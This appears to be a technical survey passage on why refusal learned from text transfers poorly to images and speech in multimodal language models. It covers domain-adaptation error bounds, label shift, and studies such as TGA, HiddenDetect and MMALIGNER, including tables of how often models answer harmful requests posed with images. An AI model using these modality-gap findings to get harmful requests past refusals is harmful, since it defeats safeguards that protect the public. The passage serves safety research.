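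The proof of the first result uses points that alternate along a line. Suppose 1,000 written requests, all harmless, occupy the odd positions, 1,000 photographs occupy the even positions, and H contains only thresholds. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and an interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so the divergence is only 0.001. If the photographs are all harmless, λ* is 0, and if they are all harmful, it is 0.999. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Any rule's target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A discriminator that could tell odd positions from even ones would distinguish the channels, but the theorem gives a similar counterexample for any class of finite VC dimension.

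The covariate shift assumption helps very little here because it restricts only inputs that occur in both channels. No photograph is also a written request, so a developer who applies one policy everywhere automatically satisfies the assumption on the raw inputs.

The second result uses rules that comply with requests below a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 and refuse those above it. Written requests are spread evenly over the scale and are harmful only between 0.97 and 0.99. All photographs lie above 0.99, where their positions alternate with those of the written requests, and they all have the same unknown label. If the photographs are harmless, complying with everything gives a joint error of 0.02. If they are harmful, a threshold at 0.97 gives a joint error of 0.01. So λ* is small in both cases, but the learner can't tell which case it is in.

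A popular alternative to matching, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, also fails in this construction. Ordinary training on the text would put the threshold at 0.97, and the model would refuse all the photographs. Giving more weight to the text above 0.99 would make it comply with them. That change reduces the target error from 1 to 0 if the photographs are harmless, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are harmful.

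A single labelled photograph would settle the matter in both constructions. Redko and colleagues describe a result by Ben-David and Urner from 2012 that shows how much such a label can be worth. The target inputs are all harmful or all harmless, the source covers them well, and the only rules allowed are "always refuse" and "always comply". Without target labels, a learner that is to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ still needs at least

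√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs)

examples, counting both channels. With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 775,000. Assuming that similar inputs tend to have the same label doesn't remove the problem, because the number then grows exponentially with the dimension of the input.

These worst-case theorems show that no algorithm can guarantee transfer given only covariate shift and one of the other conditions. They don't show that real photographs are arranged so unfavorably.

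### Lost information and missing overlap

The failures so far depend on maps or labels chosen to cause them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that dropping a feature can be enough. In their example, inputs have two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and target inputs fill the other two. The representation may keep only one coordinate.

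We could read the second coordinate as harm and the first as politeness. In text, harmful requests are rude and harmless ones are polite, while in photographs the pairing is reversed. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both channels and predicts the source labels perfectly. A rule based on harm has a target error of 0, while one based on politeness has a target error of 1. An ideal invariant representation exists in this example, and covariate shift holds for the full inputs, but we cannot tell from the training data which coordinate to keep.

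Covariate shift can fail when g discards information, because the probability of harm at a representation z is an average over all the inputs that g maps to z, and the two channels may contain those inputs in different proportions. Johansson and colleagues also prove that fixing g never raises the divergence or lowers λ*, compared with rules of the same form in which g can vary. An invertible g would avoid losing information, but it couldn't bring together channels that don't already overlap.

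They propose a bound that separates these problems:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + support gap + information loss

The reweighted source error counts source examples more heavily in regions where the target is denser. The support gap is how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where the source has few or no examples. The information loss compares the rule's error on the target's representations under the target's labels with its error under the labels that source inputs have at the same points, so estimating it requires target labels.

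In the exchanged-clusters example, the reweighted source error and the support gap are both zero, so the information loss accounts for the whole 0.10. The lost information is which channel an input came from. A rule with access to the channel could refuse region A for text and region B for photographs without error, but marginal matching is designed to remove all trace of the channel. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) reach a similar decomposition as an exact equation, in which target error is the sum of source error, a term for differences in labels given the representation, and a term for differences in the distribution of representations. Only the label term is above zero in this example.

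Matching can also be stricter than necessary, a different weakness that the support gap addresses. For refusal to transfer, text needs to cover the kinds of requests that occur as photographs, but it doesn't need to contain them in the same proportions. Johansson and colleagues compare a case in which the source covers the target completely with one in which it doesn't. A standard measure of the distance between distributions is larger in the fully covered case, while their support gap is 0 there and 0.33 in the other. Where the source has no coverage, matching only hides the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that similar marginals cannot create labels where the source has no information.

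Johansson and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The source had all ten digits, and they removed digits from the target one at a time. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as more digits were removed, even though the source still covered everything in the target. When the target digits also had photographs as backgrounds, matching helped while few digits were missing, but as more were removed it ended up no better than training on the source alone.

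They then froze the representation and refitted the final classifier on labelled target images. The refitted classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the representation still separated the digits, and the mistakes came from applying the source classifier to it. Likewise, a refusal classifier trained on labelled photographs can be very accurate even if refusal doesn't transfer. In the exchanged-clusters example, such a classifier would score 100% by learning to refuse region B.

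### When unpaired data identifies shared content

Researchers in a related field have worked out when matching unpaired samples leads to the right correspondence between them. The obstacle is any map that rearranges the inputs but leaves their distribution unchanged. The reflection z → 1 − z on the line between 0 and 1 is such a map, and it is exactly how the wrong version of g differs from the right one in the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that such maps exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

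These rearrangements also occur in practice. Shrestha and colleagues show that several matching methods turn a 7 into a different digit when translating handwritten digits into rotated ones. Requiring the translation to be reversible, as the image-translation method CycleGAN does, doesn't prevent this. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) notes that an invertible map need not preserve an input's meaning. For example, a map that exchanges two clusters is reversible, because exchanging them again returns every input to where it started.

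Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, prove some positive results for a linear model. Each input is a linear mixture of shared content c, such as what a request is about, and private features p, such as the lighting of a photograph. The method looks for one linear map per channel that gives the outputs the same distribution, with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. Recovering c in the same form from both channels takes two conditions:

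- The private features make the channels differ enough. More exactly, any slab-shaped region of latent values that depends on the private features must have different probabilities in the two channels, at least after rescaling. This keeps p out of the result.
- The components of c are statistically independent and non-Gaussian, no component has the same distribution as a rescaled version of another, and none has a distribution symmetric about zero. (Instead of being independent and non-Gaussian, the components may fill a box.) This rules out rotations and reflections.

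The example on the line violates the ban on symmetry because a uniform distribution is symmetric about its midpoint. If the distribution were skewed, with a few harmful requests far out on one side, a linear reflection would be detectable. But a nonlinear network, which the linear model doesn't cover, could still exchange two small clusters undetected.

Timilsina and colleagues report that their method often performed poorly on real data, and they suspect that the data did not meet the second condition. That condition is unnecessary if both channels mix their components in the same way and the method applies the same linear map to both, because the method then cannot rearrange one channel independently of the other. It is also unnecessary if a few paired examples are available.

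Results for nonlinear models need assumptions that are just as hard to check. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) requires every set of latent values that depends on style, and not only on content, to have different probabilities in at least two domains. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several labelled sources and assumes that domains differ in only a few ways.

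Labels can prevent the exchange more directly. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) cites a proof that matching as few as two conditional distributions can be enough to identify the correct translation. For refusal, matching the distributions of harmful and harmless inputs separately rules out exchanging the two classes by definition, although it may still mix up different kinds of harmful request.

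### Do pretrained models avoid the exchange?

Even if the objective allows an exchange, training may be unlikely to find it, because matching starts from pretrained models that already place inputs largely by meaning. A photograph of a bomb should begin near text about bombs, and moving it near text about medicine would take a large and unnecessary change to the network. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (2017) builds on a similar idea, the Simplicity Principle, which is roughly that the simplest map aligning two distributions tends to be the intended one.

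This seems plausible for wholesale exchanges between unrelated subjects, but simplicity doesn't always distinguish the right map from the wrong one. In the counterexample on the line, the right map is a reflection and the wrong one is a shift, which is at least as simple.

Some of the best evidence for the reply comes from Timilsina and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar representations. They trained classifiers on one collection of images, such as clip art, and tested them on another, such as photographs.

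| Method | Office-31 accuracy | Office-Home accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | 86.1% | 65.2% |
| CLIP features without matching | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| CLIP features with linear matching | 93.0% | 87.2% |

Matching improved on plain CLIP in 17 of the 18 tests and tied in the other, where both scored 100%. So good initial placement accounted for most of the accuracy, and matching added a little, with no sign that it exchanged classes. The comparison with domain-adversarial training is less informative, because CLIP had learned from far more data. All the collections contained only images, so the experiments don't test transfer from text. CLIP also learned from images paired with captions, so its success doesn't show that unpaired matching would find the right arrangement by itself.

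Representations that place inputs by meaning may also be too coarse for refusal. Questions about lethal and safe doses of a drug have nearly the same subject, so a small error could place a photograph of the harmful question next to the text of the harmless one. That error would hardly change a measure of overall similarity.

Researchers could get better evidence by applying the refusal rule learned from text, without refitting it, to labelled photographs of each kind of harmful request and to the harmless photographs that most resemble them. A small sample can be enough. If the model refused all of 59 randomly chosen harmful photographs of one kind, researchers could be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 5% of that kind. They could also check whether the nearest written request to each photograph has the same label, both before and after matching. They should report the results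 for harmful photographs separately.

Repeating the matching from different random starting weights would test whether the objective determines how inputs are matched. If the runs produced different decisions for the same photograph, the outcome would depend partly on chance. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence, because every run could contain the same error.

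## The error floor when channels differ in their share of harmful requests

If written and spoken requests have the same distribution of representations, the model refuses the same share of requests in both channels, so it must make errors when the share of harmful requests differs between them. This difference, called label shift, is likely in practice because text datasets for refusal training contain many harmful requests, while a sample of ordinary speech contains few. Label shift causes errors with any invariant representation, even if training happens to avoid the exchanges described in the previous section.

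### Deriving the floor

Let p_S and p_T be the shares of requests that are harmful in the source and the target, and let r_S and r_T be the shares that the model refuses. If a model refuses a share r when a share p is harmful, it is wrong on at least |r − p| of the requests, so

|r_S − p_S| ≤ source error and |r_T − p_T| ≤ target error

The representations that lead to refusal form a set. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set, which makes it the divergence with no restriction on the class of classifiers. The refusal rates in the two channels therefore differ by at most TV. Going from p_S to p_T by way of r_S and r_T gives

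|p_S − p_T| ≤ source error + TV + target error

and rearranging gives the floor:

source error + target error ≥ |p_S − p_T| − TV

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this for algorithmic fairness, where the two populations are social groups instead of channels.

Suppose 50% of requests in a text set are harmful, but only 5% of requests in speech traffic are. Under exact invariance, the total variation (TV) distance between the two channels' representations is 0, so their error rates must sum to at least 0.45. A model that makes no mistakes on text then gets at least 45% of spoken requests wrong. If the two error rates were equal, each would be at least 22.5%.

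A model that decides every request correctly in both channels must have a TV of at least 0.45, because correct decisions give information about the channel. Someone who knew only whether the model had refused could guess "text" after a refusal and "speech" after an answer. They would be correct for 50% of text requests and 95% of speech requests, or 72.5% on average. Domain-adversarial training pushes this accuracy toward 50%, which conflicts with deciding every request correctly.

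We can't calculate the floor from a discriminator's accuracy, because accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, and a larger TV lowers the floor. Refusal rates are more useful because, as Zhao and Gordon note, the difference between them can replace TV in the inequality. If the model refuses 50% of text requests and 12% of spoken ones, its error rates on the two channels must add up to at least 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07.

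Multimodal models have separate encoders for images and sound, but Zhao and colleagues show that this does not remove the error floor, because the floor depends only on the distributions of Z and not on how the model computes them. The floor disappears if the later layers also receive the request's channel as input, since the decision then depends on more than Z.

### The Jensen-Shannon version

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar floor with a different measure of distance. If a fair coin decides which of the two channels a request is drawn from, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the number of bits that the request's representation gives about which channel it came from. The divergence is 0 if the two channels' distributions of representations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Its square root, d_JS, satisfies the triangle inequality.

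The model computes its decision from Z, and no computation on Z can add information about the channel. This is the data processing inequality, and it means that d_JS between the decisions in the two channels is at most d_JS between the representations. Going from the correct labels in one channel to those in the other by way of the decisions gives

d_JS(labels) ≤ d_JS(representations) + √(source error) + √(target error)

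The square roots come from a lemma of Lin's, by which the Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than TV. Within one channel, TV between the labels and the decisions is at most the error. Since √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)), it follows that

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))²

provided that the labels are at least as far apart as the representations.

When harmful requests make up 50% of one channel and 5% of the other, a correct label gives 0.205 bits of information about the channel. Under exact invariance the floor is half of this, about 0.10, compared with 0.45 from the simpler argument, and it is never more than half the simpler floor. It is lower because Lin's lemma replaces the divergence with something larger, and the last step can weaken the bound by another factor of two. If the source error is zero, the line before that step already gives a target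 error of at least 0.205.

The order can reverse when the match is imperfect. Suppose no text requests are harmful, 10% of speech requests are, and Z is a single yes-or-no feature present in 45% of text and 55% of speech. TV is 0.10, so the simple floor is zero, while the Jensen-Shannon floor is about 0.01. Both floors are zero when the shares are equal, but the errors in the previous section's counterexample still added up to 1. Equal shares are therefore necessary but not sufficient for an invariant representation to work perfectly.

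### Over-refusal in one direction, compliance in the other

In the example, a model that is perfect on text refuses 50% of spoken requests, though only 5% are harmful, so it must refuse about half of harmless speech. If it refuses all the harmful requests, the other 45 points are harmless ones, or 47% of harmless speech. But the error floor does not guarantee that it refuses the harmful ones. If the representations of harmful speech match those of harmless text, the model answers every harmful spoken request and refuses 53% of harmless speech.

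Now suppose the text is ordinary traffic, 5% of it harmful, and the target is a set of photographs collected for safety testing, half of them harmful. The floor is again 0.45, but the model refuses only 5% of the photographs, so it answers at least 90% of the harmful ones.

### Matching on handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues tested their prediction with domain-adversarial training on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and one of photographed house numbers, SVHN. The collections contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four transfers the researchers plotted, accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training images kept improving. When they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, cutting the share of those digits from about half to 23%, and repeated the transfer to USPS, the decline was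 more pronounced.

This pattern fits the theory, but longer training could also lower accuracy by swapping digits that are equally common. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) provides a clearer test. Its source data always had equal numbers of all ten digits, while the target data had either all ten or only five.

| Transfer | Digits in target | Source training only | With domain-adversarial matching |
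|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% |

With more than two classes, the total variation distance (TV) between the label distributions replaces |p_S − p_T|. TV is at least 0.5 when half the digits are missing from the target, so a model with no source error and a perfect match could reach at most 50% accuracy on the target. Three of the four results with missing digits are at or below that limit. The fourth, 57.6%, can exceed it because the match and the source classifier may be imperfect. Matching improved accuracy considerably when all ten digits were present, but reduced it in three of the four tests with missing digits.

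The agreement was even closer on artificial data with two classes, split 50–50 in the source and 10–90 in the target. The theoretical limit on accuracy is 60%, and domain-adversarial training averaged 59.1%. Training on the source alone reached 89.4%.

Zhao and Gordon varied the strength of matching in a task of predicting from census data who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. At the strongest setting, the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions had fallen from 0.189 to 0.028. The sum of their error rates had risen from 0.275 to 0.360, and the floor on that sum from 0.008 to 0.169. The actual sum stayed well above the floor throughout, so the floor did not force this increase, though error did rise as expected.

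### Matching harmful with harmful

Class-conditional matching removes the floor. The earlier bound on target compliance does not involve p_S or p_T, so if harmful requests have the same distribution of representations in both channels, the harmful-compliance rate carries over whether 5% or 50% of speech is harmful. The same goes for over-refusal. For example, suppose the model answers 2% of harmful text and refuses 4% of harmless text. Its error is 0.03 on text that is 50% harmful and 0.039 on speech that is 5% harmful. The sum of 0.069 is far below 0.45, which is possible because the marginal distributions now differ:

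TV = |p_S − p_T| × (TV between harmful and harmless representations)

If the model separates the two classes well, this is close to 0.45, and a good discriminator identifies the channel about 72% of the time. A developer who used such a discriminator to judge the match would conclude that the match had failed. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that marginal and class-conditional matching cannot both hold when the shares differ, unless the representations lose the distinction between classes.

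Luo and Ren also show that class-conditional matching permits zero error only if the classes do not overlap. Where they do overlap, the decision that minimises errors depends on the channel's share of harmful requests. Suppose that half of text requests are harmful but only 5% of speech requests are, and that a representation is three times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. A request with this representation has a 75% chance of being harmful in text but only a 14% chance in speech. Minimising errors would mean refusing such requests in text and answering them in speech. This would make the harmful-compliance rate higher in speech, so a developer who wants equal protection should use the same rule in both channels.

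Class-conditional matching needs labelled spoken requests, a cost that the other remedies try to avoid.

### Reweighting the source

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the term generalized label shift for cases where the class-conditional distributions of Z agree and only the shares differ. Their method weights each harmful source request by p_T/p_S and each harmless one by (1 − p_T)/(1 − p_S). In the running example these weights are 0.1 and 1.9, so the text counts as if it were 5% harmful. Training then matches the speech to the reweighted text.

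A perfect match after correct reweighting implies class-conditional matching if harmful and harmless requests occupy separate regions and each class occupies the same region in both channels. That assumption itself rules out exchanges. When both channels have the same share of harmful requests, the weights are all 1, and the method is ordinary marginal matching, with the failures described in the previous section.

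Developers can estimate the weights without target labels. Let c be the harmful-compliance rate and o the over-refusal rate, both measured on text. If both rates carry over to speech, then

r_T = p_T × (1 − c) + (1 − p_T) × o, so p_T = (r_T − o) / (1 − c − o)

With c = 10%, o = 5% and a speech refusal rate of 9.25%, the estimate of p_T is 5%. (For more than two classes, the method solves the same kind of equations using a table of the classifier's mistakes on the source.)

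The estimate is weak because it assumes the transfer that a developer hopes to achieve. Suppose the model answers 60% of harmful spoken requests and still refuses 5% of harmless ones. It then refuses only 6.75% of all spoken requests, and the formula gives a harmful share of about 2% instead of 5%. The model also refuses 6.75% of text reweighted to that share, so matching the two channels does not train the model to refuse more speech. Tachet des Combes and colleagues say that their weights need not converge to the true ones. They also prove that once the source error is zero and the match is perfect, the estimate returns whatever weights training used for the match, even if those weights are wrong.

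The method nevertheless beat ordinary domain-adversarial training in all 100 digit-transfer tasks with different class shares, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and its advantage tended to grow with the difference in shares. In another digit test, they kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. Ordinary matching reached 83.2%. Applying the true weights only to the matching loss raised this to 94.4%, while applying them only to the classification loss gave 84.5%, so nearly all the gain came from correcting the matching loss.

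These figures are the best test accuracies at any point in training. This favors ordinary matching, because its accuracy fell after a few epochs and a developer without target labels would not know when to stop. The reweighted version's accuracy kept rising.

### Relaxing the match

Wu and colleagues keep the source as it is and change the requirement. Instead of asking for identical distributions, they let the target be denser than the source at any representation by a factor of up to 1 + β:

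P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

The source then has to cover the target but can have different proportions. For a model to be perfect in both channels, the refused region must have probability p_S in the source and p_T in the target, and the rest must have 1 − p_S and 1 − p_T. This requires

1 + β ≥ max{p_T/p_S, (1 − p_T)/(1 − p_S)}

Going from text that is 50% harmful to speech that is 5% harmful requires a β of at least 0.9, while the opposite direction requires at least 9. Source mistakes can become up to 1 + β times as common in the target, so with β = 9, a source error of 0.02 could contribute as much as 0.20 to the target error.

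One version of the method with β = 4 beat source-only training in all six digit tests. On the transfer from MNIST to USPS with digits 0 to 4, its accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 50.0% for exact matching. It did worse than exact matching only on the transfer from USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, where its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 81.9%.

This method needs no target labels, only a rough idea of how far the shares might differ. However, it can still match harmful requests with harmless ones. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that chains of similar inputs with the same label connect the target to the source. In one of their examples, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, the target contains medium-sized and large ones, and the medium-sized animals link the two. No such chain links a sound recording to a string of characters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge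 that their assumptions may not cover completely separate domains, so the guarantee does not extend to different modalities.

### Balancing the data used for matching

The simplest remedy is to match samples with equal shares of harmful requests. The text is already labelled, so a developer can resample it until 5% is harmful, and then only needs to estimate the harmful share in speech. About 1,800 labelled speech requests, drawn at random, would be enough to estimate a share near 5% to within one percentage point.

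When harmful requests are rare, an error of one percentage point in their share matters. If text is 4% harmful and speech is 5%, a model with perfectly matched representations and no source error still answers at least 20% of harmful speech. If text is 6% harmful instead, the model refuses at least about 1% of harmless speech. A developer who is unsure of the share in speech should therefore include slightly too many harmful requests in the text rather than too few, though this does not guarantee that the model refuses the right spoken requests.

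The alternative is to bring both channels to 50%, which requires knowing which spoken requests are harmful. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for domain adaptation with changing class shares, tests a version that balances the source using true labels and the target using the model's own predictions, then adjusts the final classifier to an estimate of the target shares. With these corrections, existing methods did significantly better than training on the source alone, but without them they did worse when the shares differed severely. Reweighting methods designed for this problem often failed to beat source-only training, which is a reason for caution about the good results of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. For refusal, predicted labels have the same flaw as estimated weights, because harmful speech that the model fails to recognise enters the sample as harmless.

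### Translation through a shared space

The floor also has a version for languages. In *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020), a system translates two languages into a third by way of a shared representation. If the distributions of representations for the two input languages differ by at most ε in total variation, then for any decoder

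error from language 1 + error from language 2 ≥ TV(correct outputs for 1, correct outputs for 2) − ε

The proof is the same as above, except that the outputs are whole sentences instead of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the German texts come from parliamentary debates and the Nepali texts from sports news, and no correct English translation occurs in both sets. The TV between the correct outputs is then 1. If the representations match exactly, the system must mistranslate at least half the sentences from one of the languages. This holds even with unlimited data and separate encoders, and even though a perfect translator exists.

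For refusal the restriction is much weaker, because the correct output has only two values and a request normally deserves the same decision in every language. The total variation distance between the correct outputs in two languages is then the difference between their shares of harmful requests. If 5% of German requests about parliament and 5% of Nepali requests about sport are harmful, the error floor is zero. The theorem is therefore an argument against language-invariant representations for refusal only if the harmful shares differ.

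A model must write its refusal in the user's language, so it cannot discard the language altogether. When Zhao, Hu and Risteski extend the theorem to several output languages, they allow for this by requiring invariance only among inputs with the same output language. They also point out that the floor no longer applies if the decoder can use the original sentence as well as the shared representation. Ordinary transformers can do this if invariance holds only at the last token.

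### Paired requests

Zhao, Hu and Risteski's positive result assumes that sentences in all languages express meanings drawn from one common distribution, and that each language has an invertible map between meanings and sentences. The correct outputs then have the same distribution whatever the input language, so the floor is zero. Training uses pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Not every pair of languages needs such data, as long as a chain of trained pairs connects them all. For 60 languages, 59 suitably chosen pairs are enough, out of a possible 1,770. The bound on the error between two languages grows with the errors along the chain that connects them, so short chains are better. (The proof adds these errors as plain distances, although the paper defines them as squared distances. With squares, the bound needs a larger constant that also depends on the length of the chain.)

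Pairs are even more useful for refusal, because a translated or spoken version normally inherits the label of the original text. If the labels agree within each pair, then

target error ≤ source error + P(the model decides differently on the two members of a pair)

The inequality holds because the model can be wrong about the spoken version only if it is wrong about the text or decides differently on the two. Applied only to harmful requests, it bounds the rate at which the model complies with them. A model that answers 2% of harmful texts and changes its decision on 3% of harmful pairs answers at most 5% of the spoken versions. A developer can measure everything on the right-hand side without labelling any speech. Swapping harmful and harmless requests would show up as disagreement within pairs.

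The guarantee covers only target requests that resemble the paired ones. A speech synthesiser can read out every request in a text dataset, but it may not reproduce the accents, background noise and hesitation of real callers. Machine-translated requests likewise lack local references, and some words should lead to different decisions in different languages.

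## Images: why text refusal fails on pictures of the same content

Giving a model a picture and, separately, its caption tests whether it makes the same decision in both channels. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, which introduced the TGA training method, tested three vision-language models (language models that also accept images) this way on 20,531 captioned pictures of harmful or sensitive subjects. On guns, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 86.90% of the captions but only 5.72% of the pictures, so it must have decided differently on at least 81% of those pairs.

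But many of the refusals would have been wrong, because the task was to describe the pictures, and describing a gun does not help anyone make or use one. Some pictures showed only alcohol or cigarettes. A blind user who asks what is in such a photograph should get an answer. The study counts every refusal as a success and does not measure over-refusal. Its figures are therefore good evidence that the two channels lead to different decisions, but much weaker evidence that the decision on pictures is harmful.

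### The layers where refusal arises

To find where the two channels diverge, the researchers first located the layers that produce refusal. A model's output stage converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer gives a rough indication of which words that vector makes more likely. When the input is harmful text, words such as "sorry" begin to score highly at particular layers, and the researchers took these layers to be where refusal arises.

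They then compared each picture's states with those of its caption at these layers, and found the two too dissimilar for refusal to carry over. When they added the caption's states to the picture's, refusals increased. This suggests that the later layers can still produce a refusal when an image is present, if they receive something close enough to harmful text. In the earlier notation, the failure comes mainly from g, which maps the pictures to states, rather than from h, which determines whether the model refuses. But adding the caption's states also gives the model the caption, so we can't tell from this experiment which part of the difference between picture and caption matters.

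Text refusal may fail on images partly because the refusal signal peaks late in the model's layers. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each layer's vector favours a list of 20 refusal and warning words, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". The signal was strong for direct harmful requests, whether they came as text alone or with a matching generated image. It was weaker and peaked at a later layer for indirectly worded requests, and adding a generated image to these requests delayed the peak further. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late.

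Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model has to work out what the picture and text mean together before it can recognise the request as harmful, which takes up layers. Their results don't show that every image causes a delay, since direct requests with matching images kept a strong signal. The word list also combines refusal with recognition, which the first section separated. "Sorry" belongs to a refusal, but "deadly" and "criminal" could equally reflect the model's recognition of what the picture shows.

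If the delay is real, it affects which layer to use for matching the channels. Matching at a layer where the model has fully processed the text but not the picture would compare a complete request with an incomplete one. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, layers 16 to 29 were the most sensitive to harm. Multiplying their weights by 1.2 made the model refuse 49 harmless questions containing alarming words, up from 33, which supports the view that these layers affect refusal.

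Jiang and colleagues also used the signal to detect harmful requests. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For LLaVA it was 0.997 on one set of image requests and 0.846 on another, made up of pictures of written instructions. So the internal states seem to contain information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse. But the harmless requests came from a general test of visual skills, with questions such as which fruit is to the right of the plums, so a detector could separate them from the harmful requests partly by their format.

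### Training pictures to land near their text

Text-guided alignment (TGA) retrieves text for each training image and uses it to guide the model's internal states for that image. An additional loss falls as these states become more similar to those for matching text.

TGA uses paired rather than marginal matching. Its loss penalises the exchanges of harmful and harmless clusters described earlier, because they would place each picture far from its own text. The loss requires matched pictures and texts, but no labels for harm.

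The model trained with TGA refused 30.83% of the gun pictures but still described more than two thirds of them. Qwen-VL-Chat refused only 5.72%, though the comparison is between different models. The researchers report that the TGA model kept its general performance on vision tasks. They did not test for over-refusal, so we can't tell whether the additional refusals were for the pictures that most warranted them.

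One possible reason for the modest result is that a loss based on overall similarity gives no special weight to the features that determine refusal. Suppose the states of a picture and its caption, each scaled to length 1, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The distance between them is then

√(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2

and all of it could lie along the refusal direction. If harmful and harmless texts are only 0.2 apart in that direction, a harmful picture could score the same as a harmless text despite the close match. Another possible reason is coverage. Ordinary collections of captioned images contain few weapons or drugs, so the match may be poorest for the pictures where refusal matters most.

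### The same request with and without a picture

More recently, *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for harmful help instead of descriptions. It used 972 requests from a safety benchmark, each available as text alone and as text combined with an image. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused and, for the open models, the share that produced internal states beyond an estimated refusal boundary, explained below.

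| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Beyond boundary, text | Beyond boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | – | – |

Refusal fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points in the four open models, and by 26.02 and 22.12 points in the two closed ones. The problem therefore also affects newer, carefully trained models, although they kept more than half of their refusals.

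A fall like this could mean that the harmful intent is less clear in the image version. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The two models judged 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs equivalent. But they saw only the text of the image version, so they could know that the intent was the same only if that text named the harmful activity. In that case, the model under test could have refused from the text alone, and the picture was not needed to convey the harm.

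A second check, of the answers themselves, is more convincing. When the models did not refuse an image request, an average of 92% of their answers dealt fully or partly with the original harmful question, ranging from 83% for LLaVA-1.5 to 98% for Qwen2.5-VL. The models had mostly understood what the user wanted, so misreading the picture explains only a small part of the failure.

### Moving harmful pictures across the boundary

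Zhang and colleagues estimated the refusal boundary in the table by experimenting on the models' internal states. They computed a direction from text alone by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones, at the layer where the two groups were least similar (layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL). They then pushed the state of each of 20 harmless requests along this direction until the model switched from answering to refusing. The boundary is the median push needed, which they estimated separately for text and for requests with images because the push required was different.

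A push of this size made the models refuse 68% to 92% of 50 harmless requests with images. They refused 0% to 8% after an equally large push in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% after one at right angles. So a direction learned from text also controls refusal when there is an image. Harmful requests with images mostly do not reach the boundary, and they lie much closer to the harmless ones than they do in text.

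Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism learned from text is intact and that image requests bypass it. The experiment establishes this only for the last step, producing a refusal. Because the push works even on harmless requests, it doesn't show that the model can recognise harm in a picture. The text rule also doesn't carry over to images unchanged, because text and images share a direction but have different thresholds along it.

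Their remedy, MMALIGNER, trains the model to move harmful image requests past the boundary while leaving harmless ones where they are. Let δ be a request's position relative to the boundary, negative on the side where the model answers and positive on the side where it refuses. With the weights used in the experiments, the loss for a harmful request is

0.5 × log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 × max(0, δ)²

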